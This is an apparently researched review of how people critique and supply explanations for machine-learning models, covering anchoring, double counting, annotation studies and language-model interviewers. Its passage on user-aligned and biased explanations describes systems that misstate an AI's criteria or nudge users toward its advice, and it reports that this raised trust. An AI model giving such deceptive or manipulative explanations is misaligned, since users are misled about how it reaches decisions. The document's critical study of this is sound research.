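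Editing the words made no significant difference to trust, to estimates of the system's accuracy or to ratings of the words' relevance. This was true of 144 crowd workers and of 94 students in a repeat of the experiment. But people in all the groups thought that the system had become more accurate over the three rounds. Familiarity could therefore account for some of what Lai and colleagues attribute to control. We can't be certain that it accounts for all of it, because Honeycutt and colleagues did not ask how useful people found the system, and their participants never saw explanations that reflected their own choices.

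Giving input can even make people think less of a system. In an experiment with 107 people, Honeycutt and colleagues had some participants redraw boxes that a face detector had misplaced on photographs, while others only said whether the detector was right. Those who redrew boxes were more inclined to think that the detector had got worse. A face is either in the box or not, so correcting the detector means dwelling on obvious errors. Choosing relevant words is more a matter of opinion, which may be why the effect did not appear with text.

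A panel saves users the work, provided they would have answered much as the panel did. Some evidence suggests they would. Ribeiro and colleagues found that, of the roughly 200 words people wanted to remove from the newsgroup classifier, 174 were chosen by at least half the participants and 68 by all of them. But the task was mainly to spot words unrelated to the subject, on which people are likely to agree.

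Agreement about which words *do* matter may be harder to reach. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023) compares rationales from different demographic groups, only in cases where the groups had agreed on the answer. Even then, young Black annotators chose words that overlapped less with other groups' choices, especially when judging sentiment. A majority vote tends to drop words that only a smaller group considers relevant, so that group would see explanations suited to other people and would not be told that words had been left out.

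Lai and colleagues similarly ask how to choose a representative panel, and how to stop developers from deliberately choosing an unrepresentative one. Asking each user individually is unfair in a different way, because people with more time or knowledge give better input and so get better explanations. A designer could start with a panel's answers and let users change the ones they disagree with, although neither study tried this.

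### Relevance at the expense of faithfulness

Greying out a word encourages the reader to ignore something that may have influenced the prediction. With the newsgroup classifier, most people would call "Posting" irrelevant, so the system would grey it out, even though that word was the best reason to distrust the classifier.

Lai and colleagues acknowledge the tension, but reply that researchers disagree about whether an explanation must always be fully faithful, and that one can be useful without being perfect. They think selection should help people process information without deceiving them, and that users should keep control over what they see. This is why they greyed words out instead of removing them. Where faithfulness is critical, as when an engineer is debugging a model, they suggest leaving the original explanation intact and adding a further mark to the relevant parts. They also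 propose that selection for debugging could instead emphasise the features that the user would find *surprising*, which would include "Posting".

The reply works if readers take grey to mean "the model used this word, but you probably wouldn't", which is a useful warning. Readers who take it to mean "ignore this" miss that warning. In the studies, participants were not asked how they interpreted the grey words.

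The higher ratings for understanding should be interpreted cautiously for the same reason. Participants rated how much they agreed with a single statement, that they had a good understanding of how the AI makes predictions. The study did not test that understanding, for example by asking them to guess what the model would predict for a new review. Yang, Folke and Shafto, in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that people project their own beliefs onto an AI and interpret its explanation by comparing it with the one they would give. If so, removing the words that a person finds odd could increase their sense of understanding while giving them a less accurate picture of the model.

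### Explanations of tables, adjusted to the user

Nobody seems to have repeated either study exactly, but a related experiment with tables tested how far this can go. Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026), in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, had 167 people make decisions with advice from an AI. The tasks were to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and whether a person would want a second date. Participants first made decisions alone, and the researchers inferred from these how much weight each person gave to each feature. The system then blended those weights with the AI's:

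$$v_{\text{shown}} = \alpha\, v_{\text{user}} + (1 - \alpha)\, v_{\text{AI}}$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the explanation shows the AI's criteria, and at $\alpha = 1$ it shows only the user's. Suppose the AI gives education a weight of 0.6 and working hours 0.2, while the user does the reverse. At $\alpha = 0.75$, the explanation gives education $0.75 \times 0.2 + 0.25 \times 0.6 = 0.3$ and working hours 0.5. The user reads that the AI relied mostly on working hours, which is false. The blending never changed the AI's advice, and participants did not know about it while making decisions.

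People agreed with the AI significantly more often once $\alpha$ reached 0.75 in the income task and 0.25 in the dating task. In the reoffending task, their decisions did not change, but they trusted the AI more and were more satisfied with it. Making an explanation less true can therefore increase trust, which is a further reason to discount ratings of trust and understanding in studies of this kind.

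This seems to contradict the second film-review study, in which explanations fitted to readers' ideas of relevance made people follow the model less, with overall agreement falling from 69.0% to 63.3%. But the two systems worked differently. Greying out the words that readers found irrelevant left the other words in their original colours, including those that counted against the prediction. Blending presents the user's own reasons as support for the AI's advice, whether or not the AI used them. A designer can build either system from the same kind of relevance judgements.

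Some researchers deliberately steer people with explanations. In *Should XAI Nudge Human Decisions with Explanation Biasing?*, Fukuchi and Yamada (2024) review their trials of a system that predicts how showing or emphasising an explanation will influence the user, then picks explanations that lead towards the decision the AI suggests. Participants in Yang and colleagues' 2026 experiment were wary of adjusted explanations once they learned about them. For high-stakes decisions, 71.8% objected to the adjustment and 95.2% thought disclosure was necessary. Participants were more accepting of it for dating, but still expected to be told.

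The conflict with faithfulness eases if people's answers change the model as well as the explanation. *Query-by-Browsing has user explanations* (2025) describes an interactive system that learns from examples its users supply. Users can now mark which features are significant in their examples, both to guide the learning and to improve the system's explanations.

The models that Rossberg and colleagues trained on understandable features also avoid the conflict, because their explanations mention only features that the models use. Limiting a model to five features keeps its explanations short but may make it less accurate. On the medical data about smoking, a model using all 24 features averaged 83.1% on balanced accuracy, which counts smokers and non-smokers equally, while both models restricted to five features scored about 75.5%. On the telephone company's data, a model with five features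 did at least as well as one with all 19.

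## What happens when people see the model's explanation first

In the first film-review study, people who critiqued highlights accepted 51.9 different words on average, while people who picked words unaided gave 11.1. Recognising that "slow" matters is easier than thinking of it, which must account for part of the gap. But a highlight may remind readers of something they already considered relevant or change their minds, and the counts don't show which happened. Highlights also narrow the search, because people checking the highlighted words have little reason to look for others.

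### Judging incomes with a model's help

In active learning, a program chooses cases for a person to label, usually those it is least certain about, so it can learn from fewer labels. In explainable active learning, as *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning* (2020) describes it, the program also predicts each case's label and explains the prediction before asking for feedback. The person therefore always sees the model's prediction and explanation first, and sees them on the cases where the model is most likely to be wrong.

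Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, tested this with 36 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, split evenly into three groups. Everyone read census records listing details such as age, education and occupation, and judged whether each person earned more than $80,000 a year. One group saw only the records, another also saw the model's predictions, and the third saw the records, the predictions and a bar chart of the five features that had contributed most to each prediction. Each participant labelled 20 records for an early model and 20 for a late one. The early model had started from two labelled examples and was barely more accurate than chance, while the late model had learned from 200 more.

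| | Record only | Record and prediction | Record, prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early model: labels that matched its prediction | 55.0% | 58.3% | 62.9% |
| Early model: labels that were correct | 66.7% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| Late model: labels that matched its prediction | 47.9% | 55.8% | 60.0% |
| Late model: labels that were correct | 54.2% | 58.8% | 55.0% |

Agreement with the model rises from left to right while accuracy follows no clear pattern, but these averages don't show how the results differed between participants. Everyone had first practised on 20 records, and Ghai and colleagues used the practice scores to measure how well each person knew the task. Compared with seeing the prediction alone, seeing the explanation too made high scorers more accurate and low scorers less accurate (p = 0.03). Low scorers were also more often wrong when they agreed with the model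 (p = 0.05). Ghai and colleagues had expected explanations to help most the people who knew the task least, but found the opposite.

The result is tentative because each group had 12 people and the study tested several such effects. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) also reports anchoring among crowd workers who saw a language model's suggestions on a deliberately ambiguous task. It leaves open whether people who know the subject would resist anchoring better. Both findings concern the label a person gives. Someone could follow the model's label for an income and still judge independently whether marital status should count.

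### What people wrote about the chart

The group that saw explanations could also comment on them. They left 258 comments, of which 142 said something usable:

| Kind of comment | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Raise or lower a weight | 81 | "Too much weight put into being married" |
| Remove or add a feature, or reverse its direction | 28 | "not sure why females would be rated negatively" |
| Rank or compare features | 12 | "occupation should be ranked more positively than marital status" |
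| Combine features | 10 | "hours per week not so important in farming, fishing" |
| Dispute the overall logic | 6 | "literally all of the information points to earning more than 80,000" |
| Remark on how the explanation changed over time | 5 | One job's weights kept jumping back and forth |

People who had seen only the prediction wrote mostly about the person's job. The chart drew attention to features that people probably wouldn't have mentioned otherwise, since recognizing features is easier than recalling them. But it also limited what people discussed. Only one participant asked for a feature that the chart left out, even though everyone had an empty text box.

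The disputes about logic can also mislead designers. Most people in the census earned less than $80,000, so the model's starting point strongly favored a low income, which the chart showed as a separate bar. The participant who complained that everything pointed to a high income had apparently overlooked that bar. A designer who accepted the complaint would try to fix the model instead of the chart.

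Ghai and colleagues doubt that a model should learn directly from such comments. The median comment on weights dealt with a single feature, and people asked for "less" weight without saying how much less. Correcting a few conspicuous features can make a model fit the cases people discussed but do worse on others. Methods like LIME add a technical obstacle because their scores come from a separate, simpler model. A person can say that a feature's bar should be shorter, but the bar doesn't show how to change the original model to shorten it. Ghai and colleagues suggest treating the comments as weak signals or cross-checking them between several people.

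A plain rating may be more dependable. Participants rated explanations higher when the model's prediction was correct than when it was wrong.

### Counting the same data twice

If a person's answers go back into the model that produced the explanation, the system can mistake an echo of its own data for new evidence. Suppose a model is learning to predict star ratings from the words in product reviews:

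1. In its training reviews, the model finds a pattern suggesting that "heavy" is relevant, and puts the probability at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1.
2. A person with no opinion about "heavy" sees this figure, trusts it and answers 80%. The system treats the answer as independent evidence, also worth 4 to 1. It multiplies the two and arrives at 16 to 1, or 94%.

The person added no information, but the system's confidence is now much higher. If the pattern was a fluke in a small set of reviews, that increase in confidence is a mistake.

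Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017), in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*, correct for this by working out what the person must have known beforehand. They assume that people combine the displayed probability with their own knowledge as Bayes' theorem prescribes. Write $p$ for the probability on the screen, $q$ for the person's answer, and $A$ for the strength of the person's own evidence, where 0.5 means none. Then

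$$\frac{A}{1-A} = \frac{q/(1-q)}{p/(1-p)}$$

In the example, an answer of 80% gives a ratio of 1, so the system learns nothing and stays at 80%. An answer of 90% gives a ratio of 9 ÷ 4, or 2.25, and the system moves to exactly 90%. The correction matters most for an answer of 50%. The person has seen a strong claim and moved away from it, so the ratio is 1 ÷ 4, or 0.25, and the system drops to 50%. Without the correction, the same answer would count as no evidence either way, and the system would stay at 80%.

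Daee and colleagues tried this with 48 students and researchers, and kept 45 in the analysis. Participants used sliders to judge how likely each of 70 keywords was to be relevant to the ratings of kitchen products on Amazon. This was an abstract question, since they saw words without reviews, but double counting would arise in the same way with examples. The sliders started at zero for 23 people and at the model's own estimates, based on 500 reviews, for the other 22.

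The starting positions seem to have influenced the answers. The correlation between people's answers and the model's estimates was 0.46 when they could see the estimates and 0.33 when they couldn't. Daee and colleagues list the ten words on which the two groups differed most. Only four of the differences are statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce among 70 words. But all ten are in the direction of the model's estimate, which would be unlikely if the estimates had no influence. The sliders that started at zero may also have drawn answers towards "irrelevant". That can't be the whole explanation, because for "heavy", "steel", "recommend" and "good" the model's estimate was the lower one, and the people who saw it gave lower answers.

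Adding people's answers reduced the model's average squared error on new reviews from 1.835 to 1.749 when the sliders started at zero, and to 1.744 when they started at the model's estimates. Correcting the second set of answers reduced the error to 1.705 and improved the predictions for all 22 people.

However, if someone ignores the screen and independently arrives at the same figure as the model, the formula cancels their answer entirely. People who never saw the model's estimates still agreed with them to some extent, presumably because both reflected how reviewers really write. Daee and colleagues consider it a success that corrected answers had a correlation of about zero with the estimates (−0.017), but the formula probably removed some of this genuine agreement as well as the agreement caused by seeing the estimates.

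Lai and colleagues' system avoids double counting because it uses people's answers to train a separate belief prediction model and does not pass them to the classifier. The users' critiques can still lean towards the words the classifier selected.

### How much people accept, miss and save

Recent experiments on annotation, the work of labelling data for AI systems, have measured how people handle suggestions. The experiments most similar to critiquing highlights come from translation. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) studied professional translators who mark the errors in machine-translated news. These marks determine a translation's score, so they function much like a rationale. The translators received texts that already contained marks, which they could keep, change, delete or add to. The marks came from the same translator's earlier work, a colleague or an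 automatic system, and nobody told the translators which. In one document per language pair, the researchers also planted false marks on words that none of three translators had considered wrong.

| Source of the existing marks | Kept unchanged, Chinese to English | Kept unchanged, English to German | New marks per 100 existing, Chinese to English | New marks per 100 existing, English to German |
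|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same translator | 81.3% | 83.4% | 30 | 41 |
| A colleague | 61.9% | 67.3% | 59 | 55 |
| Automatic system | 48.0% | 47.5% | 174 | 202 |
| Planted by the researchers | 12.8% | 24.8% | | |

These translators changed or deleted half of the automatic marks and added many more of their own, so they were not just approving what they saw. The first row also supports the more innocent explanation of the film-review counts. When people looked again at their own work without suggestions, they found another 30 to 41 errors for every 100 they had marked, so a first answer leaves out much that the same person would recognise.

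The planted marks show that some persuasion happens too. Riley and colleagues had expected translators to keep almost none of them. The median translator kept about 9% in one language pair and 14% in the other, but one translator kept 79%. So professional experience doesn't guarantee resistance, and an average can hide a person who mostly kept the system's answers.

In an earlier experiment, translators' final marks were much closer to the AI's. For *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) had professional translators mark errors in German translations. Unaided, the translators marked an average of 0.45 errors per segment. When an AI system had already marked an average of 1.51, they ended up with 1.63. This resembles the gap between open-ended answers and critiques of film reviews, and it is just as hard to interpret, because the researchers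 had chosen a system that tended to flag too much rather than miss errors. Some of the additional marks were therefore probably false alarms that the translators left in.

The same experiment also tested whether highlights make people overlook the text that isn't highlighted. The researchers inserted obvious errors that the AI's marks did not cover, as in "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never". Translators who had the AI's marks caught 71% of these, and those without them caught 56%. So the marks did not stop people from looking elsewhere, at least when the task was to find every error and the error was absurd. A relevant but unremarkable word like "smiling" would be easier to miss.

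The time savings were modest. Translators in Zouhar and colleagues' study needed 52 seconds per segment instead of 58. Those in Riley and colleagues' study were 12% faster from Chinese to English when they started from automatic marks, and 2% faster from English to German.

Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2025), in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, come closest to finding no anchoring. They asked 18 people to divide surveillance-style videos into events and label each event as normal or abnormal. Each person worked on five videos with an AI's suggestions and five without. The suggestions cut the average time from 190 to 146 seconds, or 23%. People agreed with one another more with suggestions, but the variety of labels they used changed only slightly. It seems they used the suggestions mainly to find where events began and ended, and decided for themselves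 what the events meant. Gutiérrez and colleagues call the study a pilot and acknowledge that it could have missed subtler anchoring of the labels.

### Ways to reduce the pull

The most direct remedy is to ask people for their answer before showing them the explanation. A reader would pick words from a review, then see the model's highlights, and then add or reject words. The system would store both lists and could give less weight to words that appear only in the second. The model could also safely learn from the first list without Daee and colleagues' correction, because the reader would have made it before seeing anything derived from the training data.

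Ghai and colleagues suggested this order but did not test it. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a project that used it to label what short texts reveal about their writers. Annotators judged each text before seeing a language model's answer. The model then found some clues they had missed, for example that an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!" suggests the speaker is vegetarian. The project shows that the method is practical, but it can't show whether the method prevents anchoring, because no group saw the model's answer first. A proper test would also need a group that looks twice without the model's help, since Riley and colleagues' translators found many new errors that way. Answering first takes away most of the time that suggestions save, but suggestions saved little time in careful marking of text.

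Another option is to show part of the explanation and hide the verdict. A film-review system could highlight words in a single colour, without revealing whether the model classified the review as positive. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared several displays of AI help with no help. When the AI was wrong, three displays that combined its verdict with confidence scores, or with evidence and reasoning, significantly lowered people's accuracy. Displays without a verdict didn't significantly lower accuracy, but neither did the verdict alone, so it is uncertain whether hiding the verdict is what helps.

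Decoys are features that the system highlights although the model did not rely on them. Riley and colleagues used their planted marks to measure over-acceptance, and a designer could use decoys in the same way to decide whose critiques to trust. If one reader accepts seven of ten real highlights and no decoys, and another accepts nine real highlights and three of four decoys, the second reader's agreement means little. Good decoys are hard to choose because a word like "was" is too easy to reject and a word like "smiling" might be relevant. Decoys also misrepresent the model, so designers should tell people in advance that some highlights are false.

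Noticing an AI's mistake might make people more critical in general. In Zouhar and colleagues' experiment, translators accepted 84% of the AI's marks in the document just before an obvious miss and 73% in the document just after. But *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), a much larger experiment, found no lasting effect of early mistakes. Its 2,784 participants checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. They handled the next seven figures the same way whether the first three were all right or all wrong. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth also made no difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more of the errors.

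The last remedy is to ask people what the explanation left out. Lai and colleagues' critique form had no place for this. Ghai and colleagues' form did, but almost nobody used it. The translators, in contrast, added marks freely because their job was to find every error. An explicit request, such as "Name two words that the highlights left out", would probably work better than an empty box. The effort a request demands also matters. Beck and colleagues required half of their participants to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one, and these participants rejected fewer figures, whether those figures were wrong or right. A designer should therefore ask about missing words once per review, not with every rejection.

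A question can also help someone remember without revealing the model's reasons. In *Talking Back*, Dix, Turchi and colleagues (2025) discuss a system that responds to a surprising label by showing a very similar earlier case that the same person labelled differently. They propose letting the person name the feature that distinguishes the two cases, much as experts do with ripple-down rules. The earlier case still directs attention to some features, but the model's explanation does not select them.

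### Features a model should not use

Sometimes a designer wants people to react to the model, not just describe the task. For engineers debugging a classifier, Lai and colleagues suggest the question "Which features should the model NOT base its decisions on?" They list it as an open-ended question, but it is difficult to answer without an explanation because there are too many irrelevant features to list. Nobody asked about religious newsgroups would think to rule out the word "Posting", for example. The explanation narrows the list to features the model relies on.

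Dix and colleagues point out that an expert who sees the model's explanation can indicate that its answer is right but its reason is wrong. Neither a label nor a list of relevant words can express this. In Ghai and colleagues' study, the person who objected to counting gender against women was looking at the chart.

Anchoring is also less of a worry when people object to the explanation. It makes agreement hard to interpret, because people may agree out of conviction or just go along with what they were shown. Someone who objects has resisted that influence, so the objection is better evidence of what they think. The question still has to be clear. Lai and colleagues' participants rejected words like "bad" because the words didn't fit the verdict on one particular review. "Should the model ever use this word?" would be less open to that misunderstanding than "Is this word important here?"

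However, people can only object to what they see, and a chart of five features may leave out a sixth that matters. If a designer already knows that race must not count in a loan decision, they can exclude it from the start with an abstract rule. Critiquing explanations is more useful for features that stand in for race, such as postcode, which a loan officer might not think to forbid until an explanation shows the model relying on it.

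## Tests of whether the answers improve a learning system

Designers who collect people's word lists, ratings or objections usually hope the answers will improve a model. They can test any question by checking whether a learning system given the answers as well as the data predicts better than one given only the data. To compare two ways of asking, they also have to hold constant the time people spend answering, because half an hour of answers to mediocre questions may well improve the model more than five minutes of answers to good ones.

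Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, express the goal as finding the way of asking that minimises, on average across people,

$$\alpha\, C(s) + \beta\, A(f, \hat f(s))$$

Here $s$ is everything the person said, and $C$ is the time or effort it took them to say it. $f$ stands for the person's own judgements of cases, and $\hat f(s)$ for the model's predictions after learning from $s$. $A$ measures how far apart these judgements and predictions are, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight effort and accuracy.

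This test doesn't require knowing a person's true weights, which are a major difficulty in judgement analysis. But what makes an answer useful depends on what the model predicts. If it predicts an outside fact, such as how often other researchers will cite a paper, the answer has to be true. If it predicts the person's own judgements, the answer only has to describe that person correctly.

### Judging words without a document

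The citation experiment by Micallef and colleagues is a test of the first kind. Its participants were doctoral students and postdocs with at least two years of research experience in machine learning. Each saw 200 of the 457 keywords, ten at a time, and clicked to say whether a word's presence makes a paper more likely to be cited in artificial intelligence. The session took about half an hour.

The answers changed what the model assumed before it looked at its 81 training papers. The model was linear, so each keyword $j$ had one coefficient $w_j$, which started from one of two distributions:

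$$w_j \sim N(0, \sigma_0^2) \ \text{ if not marked relevant}, \qquad w_j \sim \text{half-}N(0, a\sigma_0^2) \ \text{ if marked relevant}$$

The coefficient of an unmarked word could be positive or negative and was probably small. A relevant word's coefficient could only be positive, and it could be larger, because the researchers expected $a$ to be about 6, which makes a typical coefficient roughly two and a half times as big. The model then adjusted all the coefficients using the training papers. A word wrongly marked "relevant" could keep harming the predictions, because no number of papers could make its coefficient negative. A "not relevant" answer had no direct effect on the predictions, because the model treated a rejected word like one that nobody had asked about.

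For 12 participants, the program picked the words at random. For the other 11, a "user model" picked them by estimating which words the person would call relevant. It assumed that words used in similar papers would get similar answers, and it used 8,554 other papers to find such words. It added a bonus for uncertainty to each estimate and asked about the ten words with the highest totals. With invented numbers, a word with an estimated relevance of 0.7 and a bonus of 0.1 would rank below one with an estimate of 0.5 and a bonus of 0.4, because the program would learn more from an answer about the second word.

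Without answers, the model's mean squared error on the test papers was 0.93, and it explained about 7% of the variation in citations. With answers, the error averaged 0.84 and the model explained 16%. Predictions improved for all 23 people. The improvement was steady when the program picked words at random, but more of it came early in the session when the program used the user model (p = 0.026), which would matter to an expert who has only ten minutes.

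Participants saw no papers while they judged the words, so this result is evidence against always preferring example-based questions. The question probably worked well because a linear model needs one number per word, and the participants supplied something close to that. If they had marked words in particular papers, someone would have had to turn those marks into general scores, as Lai and colleagues did with film reviews.

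Some participants found the lack of context a problem. One pointed out that "distribution" can refer to probability or to distributed computing, and another that "cluster" can mean a group of computers or a machine learning method. An abstract would have shown which sense was meant, but the model would still have had to give both senses the same coefficient. Others knew that a word was common in artificial intelligence but weren't sure how common it was elsewhere, and they couldn't have learned that from a single paper.

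The experiment doesn't show that isolated words are better than examples, since nobody marked words in papers for comparison. The answers also didn't come from memory alone, because the screen showed how papers containing each word had fared in the training data, and most participants said they had looked at this at least occasionally. This risks counting the same data twice.

Other projects have also reduced prediction error by asking about features without showing examples. Daee and colleagues' experiment did so with the sliders for kitchen-product keywords. In *Improving drug sensitivity predictions in precision medicine through active expert knowledge elicitation* (2017), Sundin, Peltola and colleagues asked an expert about genomic measurements that might affect how cancer cells respond to a drug. The expert's answers cut prediction error by 8% on a dataset for multiple myeloma, a blood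 cancer, with a sample size of only 51.

Questions about one feature at a time leave out how features are related. In *Human-in-the-loop Active Covariance Learning for Improving Prediction in Small Data Sets*, Afrabandpey, Peltola and Kaski (2019) asked instead whether two features play a similar role, for instance whether two words in a product review both tend to raise the rating. If an expert says they do, whatever the model learns about one word also informs its estimate for the other. This improved predictions on simulated and real data, again without showing an example. But Micallef and colleagues' 457 keywords form 104,196 pairs, so a program has to choose carefully which ones to ask about.

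### Asking for the reason behind a choice

Examples have a clearer role when people can't say in advance what they want. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, wanted a self-driving car to learn a passenger's preferred driving style. In an earlier study that Dragan worked on, people thought they wanted a car to drive as they did but preferred a more defensive style.

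The car's software scores each possible trip by a weighted sum of features, such as speed and distance from other cars, and it has to learn the weights. In a standard method, the passenger watches two simulated trips and says which is better. Basu and colleagues also asked which feature was most responsible for the preference.

Write $\theta_i$ for the weight of feature $i$, $R_A$ and $R_B$ for the total scores of the two trips, and $d_i$ for the size of the difference between the trips on feature $i$. The software assumes that a passenger with weights $\theta$ would choose trip A, and name feature $f$, with these probabilities:

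$$P(A \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}}, \qquad P(f \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta_f d_f}}{\sum_i e^{\theta_i d_i}}$$

(The full version also multiplies each exponent by a constant that represents how reliably people answer.) After each pair of answers, the software multiplies the previous probability of each candidate set of weights by the probabilities of both answers given those weights, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

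Suppose trip A is one unit faster than trip B and also stays one unit further from other cars. The software is considering three possible sets of weights and starts by treating them as equally likely. The passenger prefers A and gives distance as the reason:

| Weight of speed | Weight of distance | Belief at the start | After "I prefer A" | After "because of the distance" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
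| 3 | 1 | 33.3% | 34.5% | 8.2% |
| 1 | 3 | 33.3% | 34.5% | 60.8% |
| 1 | 1 | 33.3% | 31.0% | 31.0% |

The choice alone teaches the software almost nothing, because A is better on both features and anyone would probably pick it. The person's reason for the choice is much more informative. Someone with the weights in the first row would name distance only 12% of the time, compared with 88% for someone with the weights in the second. After the choice, the average estimate is 1.69 for both weights. After the reason, the estimate for distance rises to 2.22 and the estimate for speed falls to 1.16.

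The formula also accounts for how much each feature differs between the trips, which a general question about importance can leave unstated. If the trips had differed by three units of distance and only one of speed, even a passenger with the weights in the first row would name distance half the time, so the software would treat the same answer as weaker evidence. It can make this adjustment only because it has a record of which two trips the passenger compared.

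Ten students with driving experience tried both methods, judging 20 pairs of trips with each. They then watched the two resulting cars in ten new situations without seeing their own weights. They chose the car trained with reasons 74% of the time and rated its driving as closer to what they wanted.

Part of this advantage is unsurprising, because the method with reasons collected two answers about every pair instead of one. Basu and colleagues held the number of pairs constant but not the time. The two methods also showed people different pairs. When the software planned to ask for a reason, it favoured trips that differed on only a few features, which may have made the choice itself easier. The passengers picked their reasons from a fixed list of seven features, so they couldn't mention one the designers had left out, such as how smoothly the car braked.

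A system can learn less accurately when people are forced to give a reason. In simulations with one set of true weights, the software ended up assigning 60% probability to weights close to the true ones when users had to name a feature every time, and 80% when they could say "I don't know". A form that asks for relevant words should probably offer the same option.

### Correcting a model's reasons

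A person can also give reasons by correcting the model's own. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, propose a method called CAIPI, which works as follows:

1. The system picks an example it is unsure about and shows its prediction, along with a LIME explanation.
2. If the prediction is wrong, the person gives the right label.
3. If the prediction is right but the explanation relies on irrelevant features, the person marks those features.
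4. The system makes copies of the example in which only the marked features are different, gives the copies the same label and adds them to its training data.

If the model correctly labels a review as positive but relies partly on the word "film", the system could make copies of the review that replace "film" with other words and keep the positive label. A model trained on these copies should be less likely to associate "film" with praise. This also avoids the technical obstacle that Ghai and colleagues saw in correcting LIME scores, because any model that learns from examples can learn from the copies.

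Teso and Kersting tested the corrections on pictures of clothing with a small patch added in one corner. In the training pictures, the shade of the patch indicated the type of clothing, but in the test pictures it was random. A neural network trained without corrections learned to rely on the patch and got only 48% of the test pictures right. Adding one altered copy of each training picture raised this to 82%, and adding several raised it to slightly above 85%.

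A program, rather than people, supplied all of these corrections, and it marked every irrelevant feature and never a relevant one. In another test, on the newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, a statistical feature-selection method even decided which words were relevant, picking about a fifth of them. The results therefore show what perfect corrections could achieve. People's corrections are less reliable, as the film-review critiques showed.

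In the human part of the study, 17 undergraduates watched a system learn to classify tiny black-and-white images and filled in a questionnaire. They all saw the same predictions three times. With no explanations, 35% believed the system had learned the correct rule. This rose to 65% when explanations showed it settling on the right pixels, and fell to 12% when they showed it relying on the wrong ones. People can evidently notice a bad reason behind a correct answer when the rule is simple and they already know it. The students didn't correct anything, so the study doesn't show how much a model would gain from their corrections.

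### Open questions, yes-or-no questions and concrete cases

The nearest thing to a direct comparison of abstract and example-based questions comes from Li and colleagues. They had GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, interview people for five minutes and then predict their judgements of new cases. The 388 participants each took part in one of three tasks: saying which online articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like. GPT-4 asked each person only one type of question:

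| Type of question | Example |
|---|---|
| Open | What hobbies do you enjoy, and why do they captivate you? |
| Yes or no | Do you enjoy reading articles about health and wellness? |
| Concrete case | Are you interested in this article? (followed by an invented title and description) |

For comparison, some people wrote a paragraph describing their preferences instead. In the article task, two more groups spent the five minutes rating real news articles.

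Everyone then judged the same test cases for their task, and GPT-4 estimated the probability that each person would say yes to each case. An estimate of 0.8 scored 0.8 if the person said yes and 0.2 if they said no. Li and colleagues calculated how much this score improved with each minute of the interview, so a method that gathered useful information early did better than one that reached the same level late.

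| Task | Test cases | Compared with asking nothing | Open questions compared with a written paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 16 | All three types of question significantly better | Better |
| Stealing bread | 28 | All three significantly better | About the same |
| Email addresses | 54 | All three better, but only concrete cases significantly | Better |

In the article task, open questions also did significantly better than having people rate real articles, probably because tastes are so broad. Someone can mention tennis, space and a dislike of finance in one answer, which would take many ratings to learn. A "no" to an article on yoga could mean that the person dislikes yoga, the website or the writing style.

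Only in the email address task did asking about concrete cases have the strongest result compared with asking nothing. Most people can say whether a particular address looks odd, but have never had to spell out the rules for one. The written paragraphs made predictions slightly worse than no information did, though this may have been chance. Li and colleagues' 2023 preprint describes a participant who wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu".

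The preprint gives further evidence that general descriptions leave things out. People who wrote a paragraph about their taste in articles first rated how well it covered their preferences at 5.3 out of 7, then lowered the rating to 3.9 after seeing the test articles. For paragraphs about stealing bread, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8. Seeing the cases apparently reminded people of considerations they had forgotten, as one would expect from Lai and colleagues' advice.

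People generally rated being interviewed as less mentally demanding than writing a paragraph, especially if they only had to judge cases or answer yes or no. At least for broad tastes, choosing between open questions and cases may therefore mean trading off how easy the task is for people against how much a system learns in five minutes.

This result doesn't settle whether the recommendation is right. Li and colleagues compared each type of question with the written paragraphs and the ratings of real articles, but didn't compare the three types with one another. With only 19 to 31 people per type in each task, modest differences between the types would have been hard to detect anyway. The types also overlapped. One yes-or-no question was whether it is ethical to steal bread to feed a starving child, which is nearly a concrete case.

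Most importantly, participants had to judge the concrete cases but did not have to say which parts of them mattered, which is the question Lai and colleagues recommend asking. Some participants volunteered this information. When asked about stealing from a large corporation to feed a family, one replied that feeding the family would make it acceptable but getting back at the corporation would not. An interviewer that asked "What made you say that?" after every case might combine the ease of judging cases with the information in an open answer, as Basu and colleagues' second question did for driving.

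### Later work with language-model interviewers

How well an open question works depends on the interviewer. Li and colleagues also tried Mixtral, an open-weight model, and its questions about articles worked about as well as GPT-4's overall. But when one person mentioned post-apocalyptic fiction, its questions stayed on shelters, food storage and emergency planning for more than ten turns. The person finally asked to talk about running instead, and Mixtral responded with a question about whether running could build resilience in an emergency. Fixed examples avoid this problem because a designer can choose them in advance to cover different topics.

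Judging interview prompts only by the quality of the conversation can favor one that finds out less. *LLMREI* (2025) compares language models with human interviewers at finding out what clients need from new software. A long prompt with advice on how to ask questions led to fewer common interviewing mistakes than a short prompt, but the interviews with the short prompt uncovered more of the requirements.

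Abstract questions are still in use. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) includes instructions for a baseline interviewer that recommend scales from 1 to 5 and give the sample question "How important are real-world examples to you?" People can answer such a question quickly, but their answer may depend on whether they are thinking of a tax form or a physics lesson.

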